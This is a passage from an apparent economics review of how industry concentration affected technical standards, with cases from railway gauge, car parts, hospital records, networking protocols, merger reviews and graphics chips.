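2.40 − 0.327 × distance in hundreds of miles

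On a 500-mile route, this is 0.765, so the ratio slightly more than doubled. The effect reaches zero at about 730 miles, or between roughly 700 and 750 miles in Gross's other estimates. Rail and steamship traffic had followed similar paths before 1886 and began to diverge in the first year after the conversion, so a coincidence is unlikely. On the longest routes, though, railways lost some traffic to steamships. Removing a cost should not have that effect, so another factor probably affected freight on those routes too.

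The railways kept the savings instead of lowering their prices. On the 36 routes covered by the cartel's price lists, the only changes between March 1886 and July 1887 were small increases on two routes from Philadelphia. Total shipments did not grow faster on short routes than on long ones, which suggests that the new gauge moved freight from ships to trains without creating much new trade. Within the margin of error, however, total freight on the short routes could have grown about a quarter more than on the long ones, or about a sixth less, although Gross calls the difference a precisely estimated zero.

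### What the cartel contributed

The traffic figures show how the standard affected freight, but not that the cartel produced the standard, because there is no comparable case of the South without a cartel. Gross bases that claim on the order of events and a model.

In the model, two railways lie end to end, and freight from the North crosses the border line to reach the interior line. If the border line converts alone, the break in gauge moves to the far end of its track, which helps only the freight that stops along the way. If the interior line converts alone, its freight crosses two breaks instead of one. Suppose conversion costs each railway more than the border line would save by acting alone, but less than the interior line would gain if both converted. Then either both convert or neither does, and both outcomes are stable. The cartel's meetings gave the railways a way to move from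 neither converting to all converting, since each could see the rest commit to the same two days.

The railways still had to pay for the conversion, which Gross estimates cost at least $1.2 million across the South. Suppose two rival routes serve the same city and conversion saves each $1 a ton. If both convert and then compete on price, the price falls by $1 and neither has any of the saving left to pay for the work. A cartel that holds the old price keeps the $1 a ton, or $100,000 a year on 100,000 tons. Gross concludes that rival routes would convert together only if they colluded. But by the same logic, one route could profit by converting alone and undercutting the other, so competition might have produced a slower, piecemeal conversion.

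Investors expected the railways that crossed the border to gain. Shares in the Louisville & Nashville, the South's largest railway by mileage, rose 17 percentage points more than expected from the market's movement between late May and the end of June 1886. Shares in the Richmond & Danville, which also crossed the border, behaved similarly, but those of interior railways did not. This does not explain why interior lines agreed to spend the money. They may have found it hard to refuse because they depended on through traffic from other members.

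The cartel's members agreed while remaining separate companies, so this is not evidence that mergers help standards. They could set a common date and fix prices afterwards, which rivals in a competitive industry normally cannot do. A merged railway could have done both within its own territory, and Gross suggests that consolidation might have served the same purpose, but the data contain no merger. A merger would also have changed the companies' relative sizes, and in Crémer and colleagues' model of internet backbones, such a change can give the largest company a reason to isolate a rival.

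The specification was also unusually easy to choose. Standard gauge already covered most of the country, so the Southern railways were joining an established standard and had no rival proposals to settle. Regions without this cartel had largely converged on it by 1881, when 94% of track in the Midwest and 97% in New England was compatible. Gross attributes that convergence to several pressures, including growing trade between regions, perishable freight, competition, and the consolidation of connecting lines. The cartel probably made the Southern conversion earlier and more abrupt. Although the cartel was disciplined, its members almost always deadlocked over freight rates, which required unanimity, and left the decision to arbitrators.

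### Parts standards among early car makers

In the car industry, the number of firms did collapse. In *Intercompany Technical Standardization in the Early American Automobile Industry*, Thompson (1954) traced the technical standards that car companies agreed among themselves up to about 1930, which industrial historians had mostly overlooked. He connected the growth of these standards with changing business conditions. The standards covered parts, and drivers don't benefit directly when other cars use the same parts, so the value came from cheaper and more reliable supply.

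Shared standards stood to benefit the many car makers that bought their parts from suppliers. According to Hochfelder and Helper (1996), in *Suppliers and Product Development in the Early American Automobile Industry*, more than a hundred firms entered the market between about 1903 and 1918, and nearly all assembled their cars from engines, transmissions and chassis bought from suppliers. Buying finished parts let a company start without much capital or engineering knowledge. The 1916 Jordan had a distinctive body and interior, but its engine, clutch, carburettor, ignition and lighting were all stock items. The engine came from Continental, which supplied 12 of the 109 American car makers then in business.

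A stock part from one supplier is not a shared standard, because that supplier can change it or stop making it. An assembler that used Continental engines, for example, still depended on Continental. If several suppliers made parts to the same published dimensions, the assembler could switch when one raised its prices or went bankrupt. Small assemblers therefore had a strong interest in common specifications, while a company that made its own parts could choose the specifications itself. This argument is based on incentives and does not establish who proposed each standard or did the committee work.

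Some parts were also hard to standardise. The Timken-Detroit Axle Company would not supply axles until it knew a car's weight, weight distribution and engine power. Earlier assemblers had overloaded their axles, and drivers blamed the axle maker when one broke. A shared specification could set the dimensions at which an axle joined the car, but someone still had to choose an axle strong enough for that car.

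Timken-Detroit's customer list shows the shakeout from a supplier's side. In 1910, 35 car makers bought its axles. None was a high-volume producer, and such companies had the most reason to want interchangeable parts. By 1916, nine were still customers, three had changed supplier, two had begun making their own axles, and 21 had left the industry.

By 1920, Ford and General Motors together made three-quarters of the cars sold in the United States. Both had brought much of their parts production in-house, and General Motors had bought two of its main suppliers, Weston-Mott and Hyatt Roller Bearing, in 1916. According to Hochfelder and Helper, the remaining independent suppliers had once designed parts to sell to many customers, but now increasingly made them to each customer's drawings. Because the two largest firms met so much of their own demand, independent makers of some key components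 could no longer produce at an efficient scale, and small car companies lost access to those makers' designs. Consolidation weakened both the buyers and the sellers who had gained most from common parts.

American car makers' shift to making their own parts was large but did not last. Langlois and Robertson (1989), in *Explaining Vertical Integration*, report that parts from outside suppliers fell from 55% of the wholesale value of American vehicles in 1922 to 26% in 1926. By 1927, purchases of some components were rising again. Car makers had started to bring out new models every year, and outside suppliers could adapt more cheaply than a factory full of specialised machinery. Ford, which had organised its plants around one unchanging car, had to stop production for nine months when it replaced the Model T.

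Argyres and Bigelow (2010), in *Innovation, Modularity, and Vertical Deintegration*, used data on American car makers from 1920 to 1931 to examine how far standard components encouraged companies to buy from outside. They found that firms made less in-house as cars became more modular, meaning that parts connected in predictable ways and a maker could replace one without redesigning the rest. Makers of expensive cars, which wanted unusual components to set their products apart, made more in-house than makers of cheaper cars.

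This seems to conflict with the sharp rise in in-house production between 1922 and 1926. Both can be true if the industry total mainly reflects Ford and General Motors, while a comparison of individual companies gives more weight to the small ones. Neither result directly measures the use of shared standards, since an outside supplier may make a part to a General Motors drawing, which is still a private specification. The car industry shows that a few very large firms can replace common specifications with their own, but this evidence doesn't show how many of the agreed standards they kept using.

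Other American industries in the same years agreed on standards while still crowded. According to the historian Colleen Dunlavy, manufacturers made mattresses and beds in 78 sizes in 1919–21. The industry adopted four standard sizes in 1922, and within a decade they accounted for 90% of its output. An industry therefore doesn't have to shrink before it can agree. Beds are a fairly easy case, however, because adopting a standard size does little to weaken a manufacturer's hold on its customers.

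### Patient records and dominant software vendors

American hospitals buy their record systems from competing software vendors, and a patient's records may need to move from one vendor's system to another's. In 2018, Epic supplied 28% of hospitals, Cerner 26% and Meditech 16%, according to HIT Consultant (2020). A vendor with a modest national share can still dominate a region, so researchers can compare the exchange of records in regions with strong and weak leading vendors. This compares levels of concentration, not conditions before and after a shakeout. *Evolving Vendor Market for HITECH-Certified Ambulatory EHR Products* (2013) found no sign of a shakeout among vendors of record software for outpatient care, though it suggested that stricter government requirements might cause one.

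In the most direct test, Everson and Adler-Milstein compared hospitals that used their region's leading vendor with hospitals that used another. Where the leading vendor had 20% of the market, its customers engaged in 59% more kinds of exchange activity than other hospitals, compared with 25% more where it had 80%. Everson and Adler-Milstein suggest that in regions without a strong leader, high costs and competitive barriers discourage hospitals from exchanging records with users of other systems. Everson told Medical Xpress (2016) that vendors in competitive markets may create such barriers deliberately.

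The models would predict the opposite if the leading vendor alone decided on compatibility, because a leader with 80% of the market has the most to gain from shutting others out. But hospitals also make choices, and a dominant vendor may make connecting simpler for them. A hospital that uses a different vendor can reach most of its neighbours with a single connection to the leader's system, whereas if five vendors split the market equally, it would have to connect with four other systems to reach them all.

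The gap in record exchange can shrink because other hospitals exchange more or because the leader's customers exchange less. Suppose hospitals with other vendors score 100 on an index of exchange and the leader's customers score 159, a gap of 59%. The gap would shrink to about 25% if the first group rose to 127 or if the second fell to 125. Everson describes other hospitals catching up as the leader's share grows.

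Epic, the country's largest vendor, was the exception. Where it led the market, its customers exchanged more information than other hospitals, which never caught up. So even if a vendor's dominance usually narrows this gap, a policy based on the average effect would be wrong about Epic.

*Vendor of choice and the effectiveness of policies* shows how much the sharing of medical records depends on the vendor. Among the hospitals it studied, 73% of Epic's customers shared summaries of patients' care, compared with 32% of Cerner's and 27% of Meditech's. Some of this difference may be due to the hospitals themselves, since Epic's customers were larger and more often non-profit than average. But size can hardly explain the whole gap between Epic and Cerner, because a third of each company's hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, and 23% of Epic's and 18% of Cerner's had at least 400. The figures do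 not separate summaries sent to users of the same software from those sent to others, so a high percentage could come from a vendor whose software exchanges records easily with other systems or from a large closed network.

Other studies deal with exchange inside one vendor's network. TechTarget's *Market Leader EHR Implementation Increases Patient Data Exchange* reports on research covering 3,076 hospitals from 2011 to 2016. Hospitals that switched to their area's dominant vendor then shared more patients with other users of the same software. Part of this increase could occur without any change in where patients go, because a hospital that adopts the software most of its neighbours use immediately has more same-vendor partners.

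*Costs of Technological Frictions* avoids much of this problem by following pairs of hospitals before and after one of them changed vendor. When a switch gave both hospitals the same software, inpatient transfers between them rose by 8% and referrals by 9–10%. For patients who moved between them, charges fell by 4% and readmissions by 11%. Patients also did better when the hospital that sent them switched to software used by the area's higher-quality hospitals, and worse when it switched the other way. So doctors were sending patients to hospitals with the same software, whether or not the care there was better.

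These are good estimates of the value of compatibility, and they imply that links between different vendors' systems still worked less well than links within one. But they do not support consolidation as the remedy. Putting every hospital on one vendor's software would create a de facto standard that the vendor controlled. A shared standard that worked across vendors might bring the same benefits and leave hospitals free to switch. Julia Adler-Milstein told Medical Xpress that the networks vendors built for their own customers may explain the decline of public record exchanges, which were open to all. If she is right, the networks that improved exchange among each vendor's customers also helped weaken a shared alternative.

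Consolidation among hospitals seems to have a similar effect to consolidation among their suppliers. Miller and Tucker (2013) found in *Health Information Exchange, System Size and Information Silos* that larger hospital systems were more likely to exchange patient records internally. The silos in the title are organisations whose records move easily within them but poorly beyond them. A region could therefore report more exchange after its hospitals merged even if patients who were treated outside the merged system were no better off.

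### Electric cars, consoles, payment cards and home computers

Rosero Abad, Bekkers and Raiteri (2026), in *Open standards, closed standards or vertical integration?*, compared four industries whose products are of little use without compatible ones, as an electric car is without chargers. They used 122 publications to trace how each industry achieved compatibility and what then happened to competition and sales. In electric cars and game consoles, leading firms began by supplying the whole system. In bank-card payments and home computers, an important part of the system used an open standard from the start.

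Tesla launched its Model S in 2012, when there were few public chargers and no standard plug. It built the car, the chargers and the system for using them, so early buyers did not risk choosing a car they could not recharge. As other manufacturers entered and the industry developed common connectors, Tesla adopted the European one and later opened its own American connector and its charging network to other cars. Console makers similarly wrote their own games at first, but they needed outside developers to build a catalogue large enough to attract more players.

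MSX, an early common standard for home computers, was introduced in the 1980s to let the same software run on different companies' machines, but it failed. Rosero Abad and colleagues conclude that open standards work best when the makers of complementary products have enough reason to take part. Otherwise, a single company may have to supply everything to get the market started. Such markets tend to open up later, although the first leader usually stays ahead. Open standards also often depend on regulation or a commitment from a dominant firm.

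That last finding gives large firms a constructive role, but the study selected its industries for their different routes to compatibility, and four cases are too few to separate the effect of the route from the industries' other differences. The study also does not test what happens when firms disappear. Tesla opened its system while sales were growing quickly and rivals were arriving, which is nearly the opposite of a shakeout. Chen and colleagues' model predicts that a leader will be most willing to accept compatibility under those conditions, when there are many new buyers to attract. Tesla's decision does not show whether it would have done the same in a saturated market with two weak competitors.

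### Where the studies agree and clash

The railway and hospital studies both find that compatibility redirects business. It moved enough freight from ships to trains, and enough patients towards hospitals with matching software, that some organisations gained at others' expense. Both also find that competition can obstruct compatibility. Competing railways could not have kept the savings they needed to pay for conversion, and hospitals in regions with no dominant vendor seem to have found it harder to connect with users of other systems.

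The studies conflict over what large firms do. The Southern cartel and Tesla used their reach to spread compatibility, while Ford and General Motors turned to their own parts, and Epic's customers stayed ahead of their neighbours even where Epic was dominant. The difference depends partly on how much a large firm needs outsiders. A railway at the border needed the next company's track to deliver freight to the interior, and Tesla's chargers earned more if other cars could use them. Ford didn't need its axles to fit a Chevrolet. Record vendors fall in between. Their customers want links because they send patients to hospitals that use other software. But the vendors also compete to sell to those hospitals, and poor links give a hospital a reason to choose the vendor that most of its neighbours already use.

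The crowded industries that managed to agree could also change gradually, an advantage the railways lacked. A mattress maker could adopt a standard size without waiting for every competitor to do so at once. An interior railway that converted alone would have added a second break in gauge for its own freight, so it needed firm assurance that the others would convert with it. Central coordination is most valuable for standards that firms must adopt together. Where each firm can adopt a specification in its own time and at little cost, the number of firms should matter less.

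## Networking protocols and two merger reviews

Two computers can exchange data only if both follow the same protocol, a set of rules for the format, order and meaning of their messages. A protocol specifies, for example, where the recipient's address goes in a message and what a computer does when no reply arrives. As with railway gauge, a firm gains little by adopting a protocol that no other firm uses. But where two networks meet, their owners can often install a gateway, a device that translates between protocols, so the whole industry doesn't have to convert at once.

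Protocols work in layers. The lower layers govern how machines in one building share a cable, and the higher ones carry data between networks. In the 1980s, Ethernet competed with IBM's Token Ring for use within buildings. TCP/IP, the protocols of the internet, competed at the higher layers with an official international set called OSI and with computer makers' private protocols, such as IBM's Systems Network Architecture (SNA). Ethernet and TCP/IP won while the industry still had many suppliers.

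### Ethernet and Token Ring

Robert Metcalfe and David Boggs described Ethernet in a 1976 paper. According to O'Reilly's *The Evolution of Ethernet*, their employer, Xerox, wholly owned the system in the late 1970s. A machine on an Ethernet waits until the cable is quiet before sending. If two machines send at once, both stop and try again after a random pause. Token Ring machines instead take turns by passing round a short message, the token, and only the machine holding it may send.

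*Understanding Token Ring* (Glass, 1989) explains the advantages of having computers take turns transmitting. Urgent messages can go first, and the network can work around some broken cables. Glass had helped design Texas Instruments' Token Ring chips, so he was not neutral. But *Sponsors, Communities, and Standards* (von Burg and Kenney, 2003), a history of Token Ring's contest with Ethernet, also describes Token Ring as technically superior at first.

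Xerox gave up sole control of Ethernet by joining with Intel and the computer maker DEC to offer it to the industry. In May 1980, the three firms presented it to a standards committee of the IEEE, an engineers' association. They said they would work with the committee, but if it wasn't interested, "we're going to do it anyway". Critics accused them of undermining a process that was supposed to be independent of companies, according to *IEEE Committee 802 and DIX*, part of James Pelkey's online *History of Computer Communications*. The three firms were using the mixed approach from Farrell and Saloner's model, negotiating while ready to commit on their own.

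In December 1980, the committee avoided choosing a single design by dividing its work into one standard for Ethernet's method and another for token passing. History of Computer Communications' *IEEE Committee 802* describes the token side as two camps with different designs that had joined forces only to stop Ethernet. Committee rules required the standards to advance together, so the token camps could delay the better-prepared Ethernet group. The IEEE approved Ethernet in 1983. A crowded industry had agreed on a text in about three years, but only by letting the losing side have its own standard.

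Ethernet reached the market before Token Ring. By October 1982, four partnerships were developing Ethernet chips, according to History of Computer Communications' *Ethernet Chips, Boundless Hope and Market Confusion*, and the price of the circuitry that connected a machine had fallen from $3,000 to less than $1,000. By 1984, Ethernet had 60 vendors. Texas Instruments' Token Ring chips were supposed to take two years to develop but took four. In May 1984, IBM announced that its Token Ring network was still two to three years away, according to History of Computer Communications, but it released the network in late 1985.

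An early start did not settle the contest. In January 1989, Glass put Token Ring's share of the microcomputer network market at more than 50% and expected it to become the dominant standard by the end of the decade. An observer then could reasonably have concluded that the largest computer company had imposed its own design.

Von Burg and Kenney attribute Ethernet's victory over Token Ring to how each technology's sponsors treated other suppliers. DEC, Intel and Xerox encouraged other firms to make Ethernet products, and those firms cut costs and improved the technology until it overwhelmed Token Ring. IBM sponsored Token Ring but made it hard for other firms to succeed in supplying parts for it.

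Metcalfe, who had left Xerox to found the network company 3Com, described the difficulty in The Register's *Ethernet at 40* (2013). 3Com shipped Token Ring cards before IBM did, but they failed when customers connected them to IBM systems because IBM had added a feature specific to SNA. 3Com would eventually work out the problem, "but we were always behind". Metcalfe had an obvious interest in Ethernet, but his account is consistent with von Burg and Kenney's. Token Ring was also a published IEEE standard, formally as open as Ethernet, but a rival could follow its text and still end up with a product that didn't work for IBM's customers.

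Licensing may also have contributed. The *Quick Reference Guide to the Ethernet System* attributes Ethernet's large market partly to how easily anyone could get the specifications and the rights to build it. According to Network World's *Ethernet vs Token Ring*, the inventor Olof Soderblom demanded royalties from the few Token Ring vendors and chip makers, which raised prices. Cheap rights and a helpful sponsor both attract suppliers, and one contest is not enough to tell how much each mattered.

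### When the suppliers thinned out

Pelkey's *In Perspective*, in History of Computer Communications, describes a mid-1980s shakeout in local networks, in which a field of more than 200 firms in 1983 had collapsed by 1985 into an oligopoly of 11 with 68% of the market. An unstated number of smaller companies held the other 32%, so the figures do not show how many firms had left.

They also do not show a concentrated market. *State of Competition*, from History of Computer Communications, lists DEC as the largest seller in 1985 with 14.6%, followed by 3Com with 8.4%, and gives IBM 6.3%. The 11 largest shares contribute about 523 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. The remaining firms each had less than the eleventh firm's 3.1%, so together they could add at most about 100. A score near 600 is a third of the level at which American authorities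 call a market highly concentrated.

Callahan (1991) wrote in *Local Area Networks*, a February market report, that the industry had not yet had the shakeout that often comes with maturity. The publisher's listings covered more than 200 vendors, and 108 companies had announced networking products during 1990. Modem makers were entering the market to make up for flat sales of their older products. The vendor count isn't strictly comparable with the 1983 one because it includes equipment and software for linking networks. Many of the 1983 firms may also have left and been replaced by newcomers. Even so, a count this large is hard to reconcile with a lasting fall to a handful of suppliers.

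| Period | Suppliers | Use of the two designs |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | More than 200 firms | Ethernet becomes an IEEE standard |
| 1985 | 11 firms have 68% of sales; the largest has 14.6% | Ethernet is about 40% of networks sold |
| 1989–91 | More than 200 vendors | Token Ring has over half of the microcomputer market |
| 1997–98 | The leader in the fastest Ethernet equipment has 19% | Ethernet is over 85% of installed connections |

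The figures in the last column measure different things, so they date Ethernet's victory only roughly, to between 1989 and 1997. Firms were still entering at the end of that period. In 1998, three of the six largest sellers of Gigabit Ethernet, then the fastest version, had shipped none the year before, according to Datamation's *Gigabit Ethernet market grows up attracts more vendors*. So consolidation cannot explain why the industry agreed on Ethernet, and it probably had little to do with customers adopting it.

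Growth may have made agreement easier. Sales of local networks rose from $152 million in 1983 to $2.8 billion in 1988, and in 1985 only about 5% of personal computers were on a network. There were many new customers to attract, and no firm had a large lead. These conditions favour compatibility in Chen and colleagues' model.

Large survivors had more influence over the upkeep of the losing standard, Token Ring. In 1988, the router maker Cisco had 4% of installed bridges and routers, the devices that link networks, against DEC's 28%, according to Pelkey's *In Perspective* chapter on internetworking. Within ten years, Cisco's annual sales had passed $5 billion. In 1998, it left an alliance that was developing a faster Token Ring, which effectively ended the project, according to Network World. Cisco cited a lack of demand. Kevin Tolly, who had helped to form the alliance, accused Cisco of trying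 to end a shared standard in favour of its own technology. Demand may well have been weak, since so many connections already used Ethernet. Even so, a firm of Cisco's size could stop a standard's development by withdrawing.

### TCP/IP and the official alternative

Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn designed TCP/IP in the 1970s with American military funding. OSI (Open Systems Interconnection) began as a plan for a comprehensive set of networking standards that no manufacturer would own. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) dates that plan to 1978. IBM already sold SNA, a networking system that it controlled.

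Government policy mostly favoured OSI. Almost every country's government opposed adoption of the internet, which they saw as a non-standard American technology, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015). Even the American government made clear in 1987 that its future networks would use OSI. Purchasing rules therefore cannot explain why TCP/IP won. In 1988, suppliers demonstrated both OSI and TCP/IP at trade shows, and computers from many makers worked together under each, according to History of Computer Communications. OSI had agreed specifications, official support and working demonstrations, but customers still didn't adopt it widely.

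Public money helped TCP/IP in a different way. The military's ARPANET adopted it, and the National Science Foundation funded two more networks that used it, so TCP/IP had users early. Noel Chiappa, an engineer who had followed these events, replied to Russell's article on a mailing list (*OSI*, 2013). He found the article fairly accurate but too focused on committees. He thought TCP/IP's head start in deployment was very important because a bigger network lets each user communicate with more people. The American government had thus helped to build TCP/IP's installed base while planning to buy OSI.

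*The Business of Internetworking* (Russell, Pelkey and Robbins, 2022) argues that private firms also mattered, and that start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco succeeded by meeting rapidly rising demand from large organisations that were connecting their computers. Pelkey's history adds that corporate buyers did not want to depend on one vendor again, as they had on IBM. These explanations overlap, because public funding paid for specifications that anyone could use, which let start-ups build products without a large company's permission and gave buyers a choice of suppliers. No comparable country funded TCP/IP but restricted its licensing, so it isn't possible to separate the effect of public funding from that of open licensing.

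The number of suppliers does little to explain why TCP/IP beat OSI, since the two competed for much the same customers in the same crowded market. SNA also lost ground without IBM leaving the market. Callahan's list of products from 1990 includes a gateway between Novell's networks and SNA, a DEC product that linked its own protocols to Novell's, and OSI software from Retix. Such products let customers mix systems and change them gradually, whether or not IBM cooperated.

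The committees behind the internet's protocols had their own disputes. By 1992, engineers could see that the internet would run out of addresses, and several groups had proposed replacements for IP, the part of TCP/IP that handles addressing. The Internet Architecture Board, a small oversight group, selected CLNP, which came from OSI. This caused a revolt in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the much larger body whose members write the protocols. Dave Crocker, who was then on the IETF's steering group, disputes Russell's account. Crocker (2013), in *OSI*, wrote that CLNP had a reasonable chance of winning an open evaluation, but the board's premature choice turned existing resentment of its authority into open conflict. The board's few members had agreed quickly, but the engineers who would have had to implement their decision rejected it.

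### Rising stakes and a slow successor

The IETF took longer to produce standards as the internet became a business. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Timothy Simcoe (2012) studied the slowdown between 1993 and 2003 using records of the IETF's draft documents. He measured how long drafts took to reach agreement and estimated commercial interest from how many participants came from companies.

More complicated technology or overworked editors could also have caused delay. To allow for this, Simcoe compared documents intended to become standards with other documents that the IETF published. Both kinds went through the same organisation, but companies had more reason to fight over the standards. He found that growing commercial involvement was associated with extra delay for standards, and concluded that conflicts over who would benefit explained much of the slowdown.

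This is some of the best evidence for the theory that committees slow down when the losing side has more at stake. It is less direct evidence about consolidation, because the internet industry was growing in these years and companies were joining the IETF. Delay came from higher stakes as well as any increase in participants, so the conflict could continue among fewer firms after a shakeout.

IPv6, the replacement for IPv4 that the IETF eventually chose, shows how much longer adoption can take than agreement. IPv4 has about 4.3 billion addresses, while IPv6 has enough for any foreseeable use. The IETF published the first IPv6 specification in 1995. The global pool of unallocated IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011, but in mid-2012 fewer than 1% of Google's users reached Google over IPv6. By 2025, 30 years after the first specification, the figure was close to half.

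By then, a few companies in many countries supplied most internet access, and a few websites received much of the traffic. Networks were still slow to convert to IPv6, because each firm had to pay for its own conversion. A machine that uses only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that uses only IPv4, so a network that converts has to support both or run a translation service. Network operators also found that many customers could share one IPv4 address. Older companies with plenty of addresses had little reason to hurry, and the benefits of converting depended on what everyone else did.

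Large firms did speed up adoption when they had a reason to use IPv6. Reliance Jio, a new mobile operator in India, launched in 2016 with a network that relied heavily on the protocol, and millions of its customers began using it without having to make a choice. Jio's size mattered, but so did the fact that it was new, with few IPv4 addresses and no old network to convert. The entry of a large firm therefore explains India's rapid adoption at least as well as the exit of small ones does.

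A company that controls both ends of a connection can introduce a new protocol faster. Google tested QUIC, which carries web traffic, between its own browser and servers years before the IETF published a standard version in 2021. It did not have to persuade every access network to rebuild its equipment first. The move to IPv6 needed cooperation from access providers, equipment makers and websites, so even a dominant firm in one of these industries could not complete it alone.

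Internet engineers have debated whether such firms now have too much control. In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518), Mark Nottingham (2023) argues that standards bodies have limited ability to prevent such control. Participation and adoption are voluntary, and an open protocol doesn't stop most users from choosing the same provider. Anyone may run a mail server, for example, but the work of dealing with spam favours large providers. Nottingham still thinks standards can help by making it easier for users to switch and for new providers to enter.

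This makes it harder to use concentration as a measure of a standard's failure. Gmail's users can still write to people who use other services, although one company runs their mailboxes. But if a few large providers decide which messages to accept, they gain control over how the shared standard works in practice, and a small provider can follow every published rule and still struggle to deliver mail.

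### WorldCom and MCI

The American government stopped funding the internet's central network in 1995, and private backbone operators took over its work. They all used TCP/IP, so the protocol was no longer in dispute, but they still had to decide which other networks to connect with, how good to make those connections, and who would pay.

Robinson (1999), who directed merger enforcement in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, explained peering and transit agreements from the department's perspective in *Network Effects in Telecommunications Mergers*. Under a peering agreement, each network delivers the other's traffic to its own customers but doesn't pass it on to a third network. Under a transit agreement, a smaller network pays a larger one to carry its traffic. At first, most networks peered with each other.

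This changed as the networks became more unequal. The public exchange points where they connected grew congested, so the largest backbones built faster private links between themselves. They then stopped peering with many small providers, which they accused of free riding on their investments, and charged them for transit. This behavior was observed before the merger rather than forecast by a regulator, and it supports the idea that large networks are less willing to connect with small ones on equal terms. But the small networks stayed connected by paying, an option that Chen and colleagues' model leaves out.

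WorldCom's purchase of MCI, originally worth $37 billion, would have combined two of the four leading backbones. The department estimated that the merged company would have 40–75% of the market, depending on the measure. *Boardwatch*, a trade magazine, counted the internet providers connected to each backbone and gave the merged company about 50%, its nearest rival about 25% and the third-largest firm 4.4%. An estimate based on the revenue of internet providers that bought connections from the merged company put its share at 70%. WorldCom and MCI claimed only 20%, but Robinson objected that they had included unrelated revenue in their figure and counted some revenue twice.

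The choice of measure mattered greatly because the department's range of market share estimates spans the 50% threshold in Malueg and Schwartz's model. The department checked traffic, customer connections and several other measures, and by each one the merged firm would be much larger than any other. Its conclusion about asymmetry is therefore fairly reliable, even though the department never settled on a single figure for market share.

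According to Robinson, the merged company could have charged its former peers for connections, starting with the smallest, or let the links become congested by not upgrading them as traffic grew. Congestion would have harmed every network's service, but the rivals' more, and customers might have moved to the merged company. The limits on peering would have made these tactics easier because a network that lost its link to the merged company could not have reached it through another network's peering link.

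This is close to the targeted degradation in Crémer and colleagues' model. But their agreement with the department adds little independent support, because their work began as advice to a rival of WorldCom and MCI during the review, and the department relied on the same body of economic theory. Before the merger, backbones of roughly equal size maintained good links with one another, as the theory predicts, but the review could not establish that any of them would have degraded those links if it had become much larger.

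In 1998, as a condition of approval for its merger with WorldCom, MCI sold its internet business to Cable & Wireless for $1.75 billion. The sale included customer contracts and the employees needed to support them, but not the long-distance lines. WorldCom also had to keep peering with the business for five years. These terms were meant to preserve a strong rival, so the company regulators had feared never formed.

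The internet remained connected afterwards, but this does not show whether the regulators were right. The remedy may have stopped the merged company from cutting off its rivals, or the company might have kept good links with them anyway. WorldCom's collapse in an accounting scandal in 2002 makes later events even less useful as a test. The review is good evidence of the backbones' sizes and the terms on which they connected in the 1990s, but its account of what a dominant backbone would have done remains a prediction.

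### AOL and Time Warner

Three years later, in 2001, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved AOL's merger with the media company Time Warner. It left the company intact but restricted AOL's instant messaging service, which showed users which of their contacts were online and delivered short messages at once. The service was the leading one of its kind, and the FCC found that AOL had consistently blocked rivals' attempts to connect with it, despite supporting such connections in principle.

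The merged company could not offer streaming video through instant messaging until it made its service work with others or signed a contract to do so. The condition did not apply to ordinary text messages, which AOL could keep incompatible. The company could ask the FCC to lift the ban early by showing "clear and convincing evidence" that circumstances had changed.

AOL's share fell from 61.5% at the time of the merger to about 58.5% in February 2003. In August, the commissioners voted three to two to lift the condition. Michael Powell, the FCC's chairman, had opposed it from the start. In *Statement of Chairman Michael K. Powell*, he argued that even a stable share would have disproved the prediction that the market would tip to AOL, since tipping means rapid growth by the leader. Microsoft and Yahoo had built stable and growing shares, and neither had asked the FCC to keep the condition.

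In *Statement of Commissioners Michael J. Copps and Jonathan S. Adelstein, Dissenting*, the two dissenters thought that a drop of a few percentage points changed little. They wrote that AOL still had more users than all its competitors combined. At its recent rate of decline, AOL would have needed about six more years to fall below half of the market. They also reported an objection that business users might have distorted the figures, because AOL had not separated them from consumers. A growing business market could have lowered AOL's overall share even if its position among consumers had not weakened.

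Both sides had a point, but they were answering different questions. The figures are good evidence that the market had not tipped by 2003. They are weaker evidence that AOL had lost its dominance, and they do not show that AOL had become more willing to connect with rivals. AOL went without the video product for two and a half years rather than make its network compatible with theirs. It may have valued its separate network more than video, but video may also have been worth little while few homes had fast connections.

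Users could install several messaging services for free, which probably limited the harm. Economides had disagreed with Crémer and colleagues about whether customers who use several services make a leader more willing to connect. AOL stayed incompatible, as Crémer and colleagues' reasoning would suggest, but the market did not tip, which is what Economides would have expected. The comparison is imperfect because both theories concern firms that break an existing link, whereas AOL had refused to create one.

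The condition may also have discouraged agreement. Powell pointed out that Microsoft and Yahoo had started to offer video, and that making their services compatible with AOL's would have let AOL compete with them. The dissenters replied that Microsoft and AOL had agreed in a lawsuit settlement to explore ways of connecting their services. The FCC had tried to change AOL's incentives, but compatibility also required a partner, and the likeliest partners now benefited from the ban. The condition therefore cannot show what AOL would have done under a rule that required every large messaging company to connect.

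The main consumer services did not adopt a common standard after the vote. The IETF published the messaging protocol XMPP in 2004, and Google later used it, but AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo kept their own systems. Microsoft and Yahoo connected theirs in 2006 and ended the link in 2012. This partly matched the alliance between smaller firms in Malueg and Schwartz's model. AOL closed its messaging service in 2017, after most of its users had moved to newer services that were also largely incompatible with each other.

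## Graphics programming interfaces

Graphics chips from different makers use different instructions, and a maker often changes its instructions from one generation to the next, but a game has to run on all of these chips. A graphics API (application programming interface) makes this possible by giving programs a fixed set of drawing commands. A driver, software from the chip's maker, translates the commands into instructions for that chip.

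A common API saves programmers from having to adapt every game to every chip. For 100 games and 50 chips, they would have to write 5,000 versions of their drawing code. With a common API, they write 100 and the chip makers write 50 drivers. But whoever controls the API decides which features programs can use and which operating systems they run on. In PC graphics, the number of chip makers fell from dozens to three, while Microsoft, which sold no graphics chips, gained control of the main API.

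### From 52 companies to three

The field was still growing at the start of 1999. Glaskowsky's *Intel Stakes 3D Claim, But ATI Takes Lead* listed 52 companies that sold 3D chips for PCs or seemed to be developing them, up from 45 a year earlier. In January 2000, *PC 3D Prepares for PlayStation* (Glaskowsky, 2000) listed 36. The true fall that year was smaller, because Glaskowsky had made his criteria stricter and most of the companies he dropped were still making chips for other products.

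The main contraction came later. 3dfx, an early leader in chips for games, agreed to sell its main assets to Nvidia in December 2000, and AMD bought ATI in 2006. Peddie's *And then there were 13, or is it 16?* dates the start of the three-company market of AMD, Intel and Nvidia to 2015.

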